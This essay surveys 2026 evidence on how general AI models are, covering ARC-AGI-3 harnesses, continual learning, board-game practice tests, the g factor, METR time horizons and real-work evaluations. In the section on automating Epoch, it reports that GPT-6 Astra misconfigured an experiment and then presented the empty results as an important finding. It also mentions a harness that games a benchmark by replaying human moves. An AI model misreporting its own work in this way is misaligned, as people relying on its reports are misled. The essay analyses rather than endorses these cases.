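| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
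| Autumn | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

(The figure for Fable 5.2 is the one Faisal gives. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% in November.)

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The company Tufa Labs won the separate contest for offline systems in December, scoring 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

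Astra was also impressively efficient, using fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. But counting actions covers only part of Chollet's definition. His formula also puts earlier learning in the denominator, which the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't account for. A person brings a childhood's experience to the test, while Astra had one of the largest training runs in history, possibly including many similar games. The score also leaves out the cost of running the model. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, most of which a person can finish in a few minutes.

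### Did the network or the harness earn the score?

The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compresses it when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran Astra with both, at several levels of reasoning effort:

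| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes Astra's score mainly to the adapter. Her best evidence is a run with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, in which Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. She also objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness.

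Other teams got similar results from older models. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. This raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights.

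But a harness can contain much of its designer's intelligence. The foundation showed how far this can go by releasing one that scores 100% on the public games just by replaying human moves. It also tested a harness that Duke University researchers had developed using a few public games. On a version of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness evidently contained a strategy, supplied by a person, that suited some games and not others.

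This objection is much weaker against the adapter, which has no strategy for playing games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra came out, argued that the official harness was unfair because it discarded the model's reasoning. With the two settings on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The argument obviously serves OpenAI's interests, but it is reasonable. The people tested at the foundation's centre could remember why they had made their last move. If a model has to start thinking afresh every turn with only its notes to help, the test partly measures how well it takes notes.

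That would also explain the pattern in the table. More reasoning per move helped a great deal with the standard harness, perhaps because the model had to work out the same things repeatedly, but it made almost no difference with the adapter.

Memory was not enough by itself. The two settings tripled Sol's scores, but tripling even the higher of 7.8% and 13.33% gives only 40%, far below Astra's 99.9%. When both models used the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol. So the newer network contributed a lot, and the adapter let it use what it had found out. We should credit the network with working out the games, but only as part of a system with a memory.

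The 99.9% result is evidence that a network can behave intelligently when it has a memory, but comparing networks from different companies requires the standard harness, because each company's adapter works differently. The foundation expects companies to build the best general ideas from harnesses into the models they sell, as happened with writing out reasoning step by step, so the boundary between network and harness will probably keep moving.

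The December contest supports the same conclusion. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics card. For each game, the agent tries a short series of actions and records which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. The model's weights do not change in response to the test games. Frieder found no single component that explained the result, and part of the work went into shrinking the model to fit the hardware.

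### Astra's notes

ARC Prize noticed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. In one game it wrote "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", which records the level, the direction a central part pointed and the length of a mechanism. It also noted what each control did.

Marcus regards these notes as a symbolic model of the world, and both he and supporters of ordinary training can cite them as evidence for their views. But the notes may be only a memory aid, with the choice of moves happening elsewhere in the network. The standard harness discards everything except the notes, so a model has to write down, briefly, anything it will need later.

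To help decide between these readings, researchers could change one rule in the notes, for instance by swapping the effects of two controls, and see whether Astra's next moves follow the false rule. If the moves did not change, the notes would be a by-product. Kenneth Li and colleagues made a similar kind of change to the internal activity of their Othello network.

The work by Zeng and colleagues makes it plausible that such rules help, since Sol improved greatly when it had to write them as a program. But their harness also gave the model a better way to check its predictions and to plan, so we can't credit the written rules alone. Astra's best scores came with the adapter, which preserves its reasoning in a form that outsiders cannot read. That reasoning may consist of similar rules or something quite different.

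### How much a child hears and a model reads

Learning a game in a few dozen moves is fast, but the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of text. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, used recordings by Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) to estimate that American children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), one of the few recent models with a published figure, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, this is 27 trillion words, or 300,000 to 1.1 million times as many as a child hears by that age.

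The ratio exaggerates the difference in some ways. Qwen3 was trained on text in 119 languages, along with computer code and far more science than any 12-year-old has met. Children also learn from what they see and touch. LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the optic nerves deliver 2 million bytes per second, has taken in about 10^14 bytes, which is more than most models get from text. However, blind children also learn to speak fluently, so vision cannot be the whole explanation. Evolution may explain more. Chollet's formula counts whatever evolution built into the child's brain as priors, but nobody knows how large a value to give them.

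The BabyLM competition limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a stricter version. Its tests include pairs of sentences such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", where the model should assign a higher probability to the first. The 2024 winner was GPT-BERT, which Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. Small models like this get most of the grammatical pairs right. So a network can learn a good deal of grammar without trillions of words, although it does need them to acquire the factual knowledge of a commercial model.

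The organisers found that entries that used more computation tended to do better, even though all had the same amount of text. Many trained on the same text over and over, whereas no child hears everything repeated that way. For 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the data. In 2024 they also invited models that learned from pictures as well as text, and none of those beat the organisers' own baseline models. This is weak evidence against the idea that language models lack only visual input, although it may just mean that nobody has found a good way to combine pictures and text.

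Outside language, small networks can learn from very little data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small transformer trained from random weights for an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It trained on the examples from about a thousand ARC puzzles, including the examples, but not the answers, from the test puzzles. It had not trained on any text, yet it solved 44% of the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, but Faisal reports that in 2026 a network of 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on that benchmark.

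These results count against the view that networks need huge amounts of data to learn. But Vakde points out that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 test also occurs in its training puzzles, and a network trained only on coloured grids can't do other kinds of task.

### Why new learning damages old

Chollet's measure covers one task at a time. People also have to learn one thing after another for decades, and neural networks have two well-known difficulties with this kind of learning.

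The older one is catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to single-digit numbers and then to add 2. As it learned the second set of sums, it rapidly lost the ability to do the first.

A network with two weights can show how learning a new task erases an old one. The network predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the answer 2, and the weights (1, 1) solve it. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the answer 3. Training on task B raises w₁ to 3 but doesn't change w₂, because the input that w₂ multiplies is 0. The network now solves task B, but its answer to task A is 3 + 1 = 4. The weights (3, −1) would solve both tasks, but gradient descent on task B doesn't find them because the gradient for w₂ is always 0.

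If we alternate between the two tasks, training does reach (3, −1). This method, called replay, is the simplest remedy, and it also works well in large networks. But the developer has to keep the old data and continue training on it, which takes more storage and computation the more the network has learned.

The other difficulty is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave a network thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. They measured only how well it learned the current task, so forgetting earlier ones did not matter. With some settings, accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the accuracy of a network without hidden layers.

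One way a network can lose its ability to learn is that its units die. Many networks use units that output their weighted input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. After long training, a unit's weights may drift so far that the weighted input is negative for every example. The unit's output is then always 0, and so is the slope for each of its weights, so gradient descent can never change them again. As more units die in this way or come to duplicate each other, less of the network remains available for learning.

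Dohare, Sutton and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the rest of the network. Occasionally, it replaces a unit that contributes very little by giving it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to 0 at first so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does, and it protects the unit from replacement until it has had time to become useful. With this method, the network kept learning well through thousands of tasks.

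The method resembles evolution on a small scale, since it discards what is useless and tries random variants while gradient descent improves the rest. It also suggests that a network's random starting weights are a resource that ordinary training uses up. However, the networks in these experiments were far smaller than a language model. Current language models also usually go through a limited number of training stages instead of thousands of separate tasks, so they may never seriously lose their ability to learn, though a model that trained throughout its working life might.

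### Remedies

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 reduce forgetting in language models. One approach is to change as few weights as possible. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025) used a model with a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any one input. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts use much more than ordinary text does. After ordinary training on the new facts, the model's score on a test of older general knowledge fell by 89%. Training a small add-on instead of all the weights, a common compromise, reduced the fall to 71%. With the memory slots, the fall was 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

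Another approach is to train the model on its own attempts. *RL's Razor* (Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with training on correct answers written by somebody else. At the same level of performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had done less damage to the model's other abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. Reinforcement learning plausibly moves them less because it picks out the best of what the model already tends to do, while other people's answers may pull it towards a quite different style.

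Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but often there is only a demonstration to learn from. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues use two copies of the same model, a teacher that has the demonstration in its prompt and a student that does not. They train the student to give answers closer to the teacher's. This turns in-context learning, which lasts only while the text stays in the input, into a lasting change to the weights. In their experiments, a single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

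In *Nested Learning* (2025), Google researchers proposed changing the network itself so that its parts update at different speeds. Fast parts can absorb recent information, while slow parts retain information that has proved useful for longer periods. The design was partly inspired by the brain, which also seems to store memories in stages.

These results make it hard to argue that forgetting is unavoidable in neural networks, but they don't yet show that a network can keep learning for years. The experiments involve a handful of skills or a few thousand facts. A method that loses 11% of older knowledge in one round of learning would retain only about 10% after twenty rounds if each round erased the same share of what was left (0.89^20). The losses may not compound this way, but a convincing demonstration would have to run long enough to show whether they do.

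### Ten games of *Earthborne Rangers*

Most companies avoid both difficulties by not changing a model's weights after release. The model can then learn only from its input, including notes it has written for itself. The research group Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test how well this works. The test uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because few people know it, so a model is unlikely to have memorised good strategies. The part used in the test has 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

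In the present version, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays ten times. It gets the rules and a folder for notes, and knows that only the last two playthroughs count. Its score is the better of those two. To find out how much the model has learned, Epoch AI also runs it in a trial of only two playthroughs, with instructions to do as well as possible at once:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two playthroughs without practice

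If a model completes 9 and 11 objectives in its last two playthroughs, and 6 and 8 in the short trial, its learning score is 11 − 8 = 3. The score uses the better of two results on both sides because doing so on only one side would produce a difference by luck alone.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that, when the test came out, models' scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player achieved. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they started from a higher level.

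The models managed their energy poorly and explored very little. The player's deck of cards also serves as a store of energy. "Fatigue" removes cards, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards to fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards per round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than eight rounds, and they did not improve over 30 playthroughs. The models also mostly stuck to a few of the 32 broad types of deck that the starting choices allow, although 80% of the playthroughs were for practice and a sensible player would have used them to try many types.

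Even a written guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives at first, though a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. So the models struggled partly because they took poor notes and partly because they didn't use advice well.

That month, outside auditors at Generality Labs questioned whether the test was fair. They found that the models could learn only through their notes and through the summaries that replace older text when the input gets too long. The notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors wanted Epoch AI to make the models reorganise their notes regularly and to warn them before each summary. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping notes in order part of the ability being tested. That seems right for a test of whether a model can learn on the job without help, but a low score doesn't show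 that the model couldn't learn with better support.

Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of one trick. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three.

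Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 then became the first models to improve substantially over the ten playthroughs, gaining almost as much as people did, according to Ou in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. The human figures come from 13 players who finished the experiment, some of whom had played the game before. To measure people's improvement, Epoch AI had to subtract their scores in their own first two playthroughs, because a person can play for the first time only once. People knew that these early playthroughs would not count and may have tried less hard, which would exaggerate their improvement and make the comparison slightly unfair to the models.

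Five months earlier, the flat scores on EBR-bench looked like good evidence for Sutton's view that current models cannot learn from experience. They now support a narrower claim, because some models can learn a complicated game from ten attempts. In September, Epoch AI stopped running a longer version with 18 playthroughs because the extra practice had made little difference to the models of the time. A person who takes up a game seriously may keep improving for hundreds of sessions.

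*EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 practical tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance, provides some evidence about longer periods of practice. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours and receive detailed feedback as they go. Human experts had put an average of 57 hours into each. *EdgeBench* reports that average performance followed an S-shaped curve almost exactly, and that agents' learning speed doubled roughly every three months across successive generations of models.

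This is fast progress, but an S-shaped curve levels off. Improvement within a single task can also come from search, because an agent that tries many solutions and keeps the best will raise its score even if it understands the problem no better than at the start. To rule this out, researchers could give the agent a second task that shares some of the first one's principles, and compare it with an agent that has not done the first task.

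Notes have an advantage over human memory because a company can give them to a thousand copies of a model at once. But they have to fit into the model's input or into files it can search, and the model must read them again each time. A copy that plays its next game without the notes has to start over, because its weights are the same as before the first game.

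## How far strength in one field carries over to others

Claude Fable 5.2 got better at *Earthborne Rangers* with practice, but we cannot tell from this whether it would also be good at bookkeeping. We might guess so for a person, because people who are good at one demanding task tend to be above average at others. If the same is true of networks, a few strong results are evidence of broad ability. Otherwise, a strong result in one field is little evidence of ability in another.

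### One factor behind many scores

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest. He proposed that performance on every mental test depends on a general factor, which he called g, and on abilities specific to that test. Psychologists have since found the same correlation between scores in most large sets of tests.

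To measure the factor, researchers give many people many tests and calculate the correlation between each pair. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. They then look for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between people. In the simplest case, every two of k tests have the same correlation r, and the best sum accounts for this share:

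share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, the general factor explains (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10, or 46%, of the variation in scores. In real test scores, it typically explains 40% to 50%. If the ten tests were uncorrelated, the share would be 10%, the contribution of a single test.

The same analysis works for language models if each model is treated as a person and each benchmark as a test. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić found that one factor explained 85% of the variation in scores across 1,232 models. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that the first factor explained nearly 80% and the first three together about 97%. But Burnell and colleagues (2023) found that three factors fitted better than one in their study of 29 models and 27 tasks, and identified them as reasoning,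 comprehension and basic language modelling.

On these numbers, strength carries over from test to test more reliably in models than in people. But a factor can come from something other than a single ability. Consider four imaginary models:

| Model | Training budget | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 20 | 30 |
| B | Small | 30 | 20 |
| C | Large | 70 | 80 |
| D | Large | 80 | 70 |

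Across all four models, the correlation between mathematics and vision is 0.92, so one factor explains 96% of the variation. But of two models with the same budget, the one better at mathematics is worse at vision. A larger budget improved both abilities, and neither ability improved the other. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated in a school with pupils of all ages because both increase with age.

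Differences in the scale of training seem to explain a good part of the factor in real models. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between the factor and the number of weights, which is only one component of that scale. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of similar models, the main factors rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified versions of the same few originals, so 1,232 models provide much less independent evidence than 1,232 people would.

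Supporters of scaling hope that a bigger budget will improve all of a model's abilities at once. Such broad gains don't give us reason to expect that training a model on more mathematics will improve its vision. The *OMEGA* experiments, in which separately trained mathematical skills did not reliably combine, suggest that transfer can fail even within one subject.

A general factor also explains less when the models are about equally strong, as C and D are in the example. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks it down by field. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and got a record 170 in mathematics, but it scored lower than Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

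Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same weakness on a different test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. The ranking doesn't cover the whole economy, because they chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be worth their price and left out others, such as government and real estate.

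### Ten abilities, ten points each

An alternative is to test each ability separately. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means that a system matches a well-educated adult:

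| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability has narrower parts. General knowledge, for example, gives 2 points each to common sense, science, social science, history and culture, with questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. The framework has no fixed set of questions, so anyone can write tasks that fit the descriptions and mark the answers by hand. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but two testers might give different scores. The framework leaves out physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues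 do not offer it as a measure of economic value.

GPT-4 scored zero in four areas, and GPT-5 scores points in three of them. GPT-5 still scores zero for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling the gist of a story later or applying a user's correction from then on. When last checked, in August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only these two models, so the project has no published score for the models of late 2026. Some of those models can learn a board game by keeping notes, but this might not earn them points for memory, because the framework is meant to test each ability directly, not whether a system can compensate for lacking it.

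The main criticism of the score is that adding up equal shares lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A model with full marks on nine abilities and no long-term memory would get 90 out of 100, though a person who could form no new memories would find almost any job impossible. Fourati (2025) makes this objection in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* and proposes averages that penalise uneven profiles. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%. Averaging the square roots of its ten scores and squaring the result gives 49%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores, gives 0% because a single zero makes the product zero. Fourati combines a range of such averages to get about 24%.

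Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They count only a score of 100 as AGI, and 100 means the same thing under every sensible average. The weights affect only how far a system below 100 appears to be from AGI. But most people quote the score to show that distance, and they may take "57%" to mean that more than half the work is done. The framework doesn't show that the last ten points are as easy to gain as the first ten.

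### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

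1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt each task, with no prior knowledge of the project. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. A model attempts each task six times, and a program checks the results. Reviewers then look for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and reads off the task length at which it predicts 50% success.

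The curve gives the chance of success as P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. With a horizon of 8 hours and b = 1, a model completes 80% of 2-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. So a manager can't rely on a model with an 8-hour horizon to finish a day's work.

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every 196 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks, put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated the doubling time at about 110 days. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

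The trend is more certain than any single point on it. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January version, and the other times were estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%.

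The same proportional increase in human time can also bring very different increases in difficulty. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. As a result, the trend overstates early progress and understates recent progress.

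The choice of tasks is the more serious limit for judging generality. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Models also do worse on messy tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks.

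METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

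Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's coding agents perform for its researchers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. The same few hundred engineers do all of these jobs, so the results are very uneven even within one profession.

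Ramez Naam used such figures to attack the whole approach in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He extrapolated from benchmarks to estimate that, on 1 September, the best models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks 26.7 hours long. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which was therefore about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may come from his method, because he converted scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons that METR had not measured. Some internal tasks may also have been impossible, and if a fifth of them were, even a perfect agent could never exceed 80%. But these problems would have to be very large to account for the full factor of 133.

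### Freelance projects and office work

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 paid freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent gets the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with what the professional delivered, and the agent succeeds on a project only if its version is at least as good.

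In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects. GPT-5, which scored 57% on the test of ten abilities, succeeded on 1.7%. In nearly half of the failures the work was complete but below professional standard, and in more than a third it was unfinished. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score amounts to about 99 projects, up from 6 for the best agent thirteen months earlier.

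The index's results are the best single piece of evidence that improvement has spread beyond mathematics and code, since no program can check whether an animation is good enough for a client. But the index leaves out much of what freelancers do, such as asking clients what they want. It also doesn't show whether the successes are spread evenly over the 23 fields or concentrated in a few.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Every piece of their work would have been sent back for revision if an employee had submitted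 it.

In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented this as an important finding about the models. A person might also set the limit too low, but an experienced researcher would probably suspect the settings before announcing a discovery.

Hong (2026) tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%, although they are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. If the index measured a single ability that everything else depended on, we would not expect a 17-point difference. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

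There are only a few of these tasks, and they come from one small organisation with its own preferences about charts. The score may also understate progress, because models will always seem to fall short on a test that drops the tasks they master. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right.

### Easy questions and reliability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), published by Google researchers on 24 November 2026, tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. The collection started from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions.

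If a model always failed the same 3% of questions, it would still score about 97% when asked them again. The score falls instead, so on roughly one question in nine, these models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Because the questions come from earlier failures, the test doesn't measure how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. It also consists of separate short questions, whereas most work is a chain of steps in which mistakes accumulate.

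A model can answer short questions almost perfectly and still fail most of its attempts at a long task. If a task has 50 independent steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time succeeds in about 22% of attempts (0.97^50). It would need 98.6% accuracy per step to succeed half the time, and 99.6% to succeed 80% of the time.

The same arithmetic could explain METR's trend. A model that gets 3% of steps wrong has an even chance of completing about 23 steps without an error. At an error rate of 1.5%, that rises to about 46 steps, and at 0.75% to about 92. Each halving of the error rate doubles the horizon, so horizons could grow steadily because models make fewer mistakes, even if they gain no new kind of ability.

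Real failures are not independent, however. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips can explain only the mixed third. Where the model failed six times out of six, it probably lacked something the task required, and trying again would not have helped. The calculation also ignores that an agent can notice and correct its mistakes.

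In mid-2026, models still did far worse than people on some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture, that require looking back and forth between parts of an image. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 problems (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. The models mostly solved different problems from one another, which looks more like luck than a shared partial skill. Newer models have come out since, so the current gap is uncertain.

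### Are the gaps closing?

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, defines AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he concludes that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition. It still falls well behind people in some important areas, but these weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

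An optimist will say that models started late in these areas. The Remote Labor Index supports this, because its scores were close to zero in 2025 and have risen faster than almost anything else. The improvement in METR's judgment tasks supports it too. On this reading, there is no missing ingredient, and models will eventually be able to do most of what they can't do now.

A sceptic will answer that gains follow the rewards. Developers can apply reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, and mathematics and code are where models are strongest. If each weakness disappears only after a company trains on that kind of task, then the number of covered fields grows without the system becoming general. The sceptic can also point out that the failures have something in common. Astra's misread experiment and the models' preference for their own work both involve judging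 whether a result is any good, and a person needs that ability in every field. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who reject a single scale of intelligence, would add that an uneven profile is what we should expect from a mind unlike ours.)

First attempts at new kinds of work are better evidence than total scores on existing tests, which can't settle the question because both sides expect them to rise. If models are becoming general, each generation should start higher on tasks that nobody trained it for, and two models with equal benchmark scores should do about equally well on those tasks. Sceptics expect scores to start low and rise quickly once a test becomes well known, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. They also expect differences like the 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra to persist.

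Naam found that the gap between tidy and messy tasks widened between June and October 2026, which supports the sceptic's view, but METR's results on evaluation design point the other way. Neither record is long enough to establish a trend. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish for tasks that are hard to verify. An expert has to read and grade each attempt at such a task, so results accumulate far more slowly than automated scores.

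## Can they discover new things and choose what to look for?

People wrote the tasks in METR's and Epoch AI's tests and decided what would count as a good result. Researchers and artists usually have to do both themselves.

### Novel, learnable and useful

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a process open-ended if an observer keeps finding its products both novel and learnable. A process can easily meet one condition without the other. Suppose a machine prints a random number every day, with one digit on day 1, two digits on day 2 and so on. If we measure the observer's error as in the scaling laws, each random digit adds 2.3, so the error is 23 for day 10 and 46 for day 20. The numbers are novel because later ones are always harder to predict. But someone who has watched for 19 days predicts the number on day 20 no better than a newcomer does, so the numbers are not learnable.

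A machine that tosses a coin biased to land heads 90% of the time has the opposite problem. An observer who assumes heads and tails are equally likely has an average error of 0.69 per toss, which falls to about 0.33 once they learn the bias. So the coin is learnable, but it never produces anything novel, because toss 1,000 is no harder to predict than toss 10.

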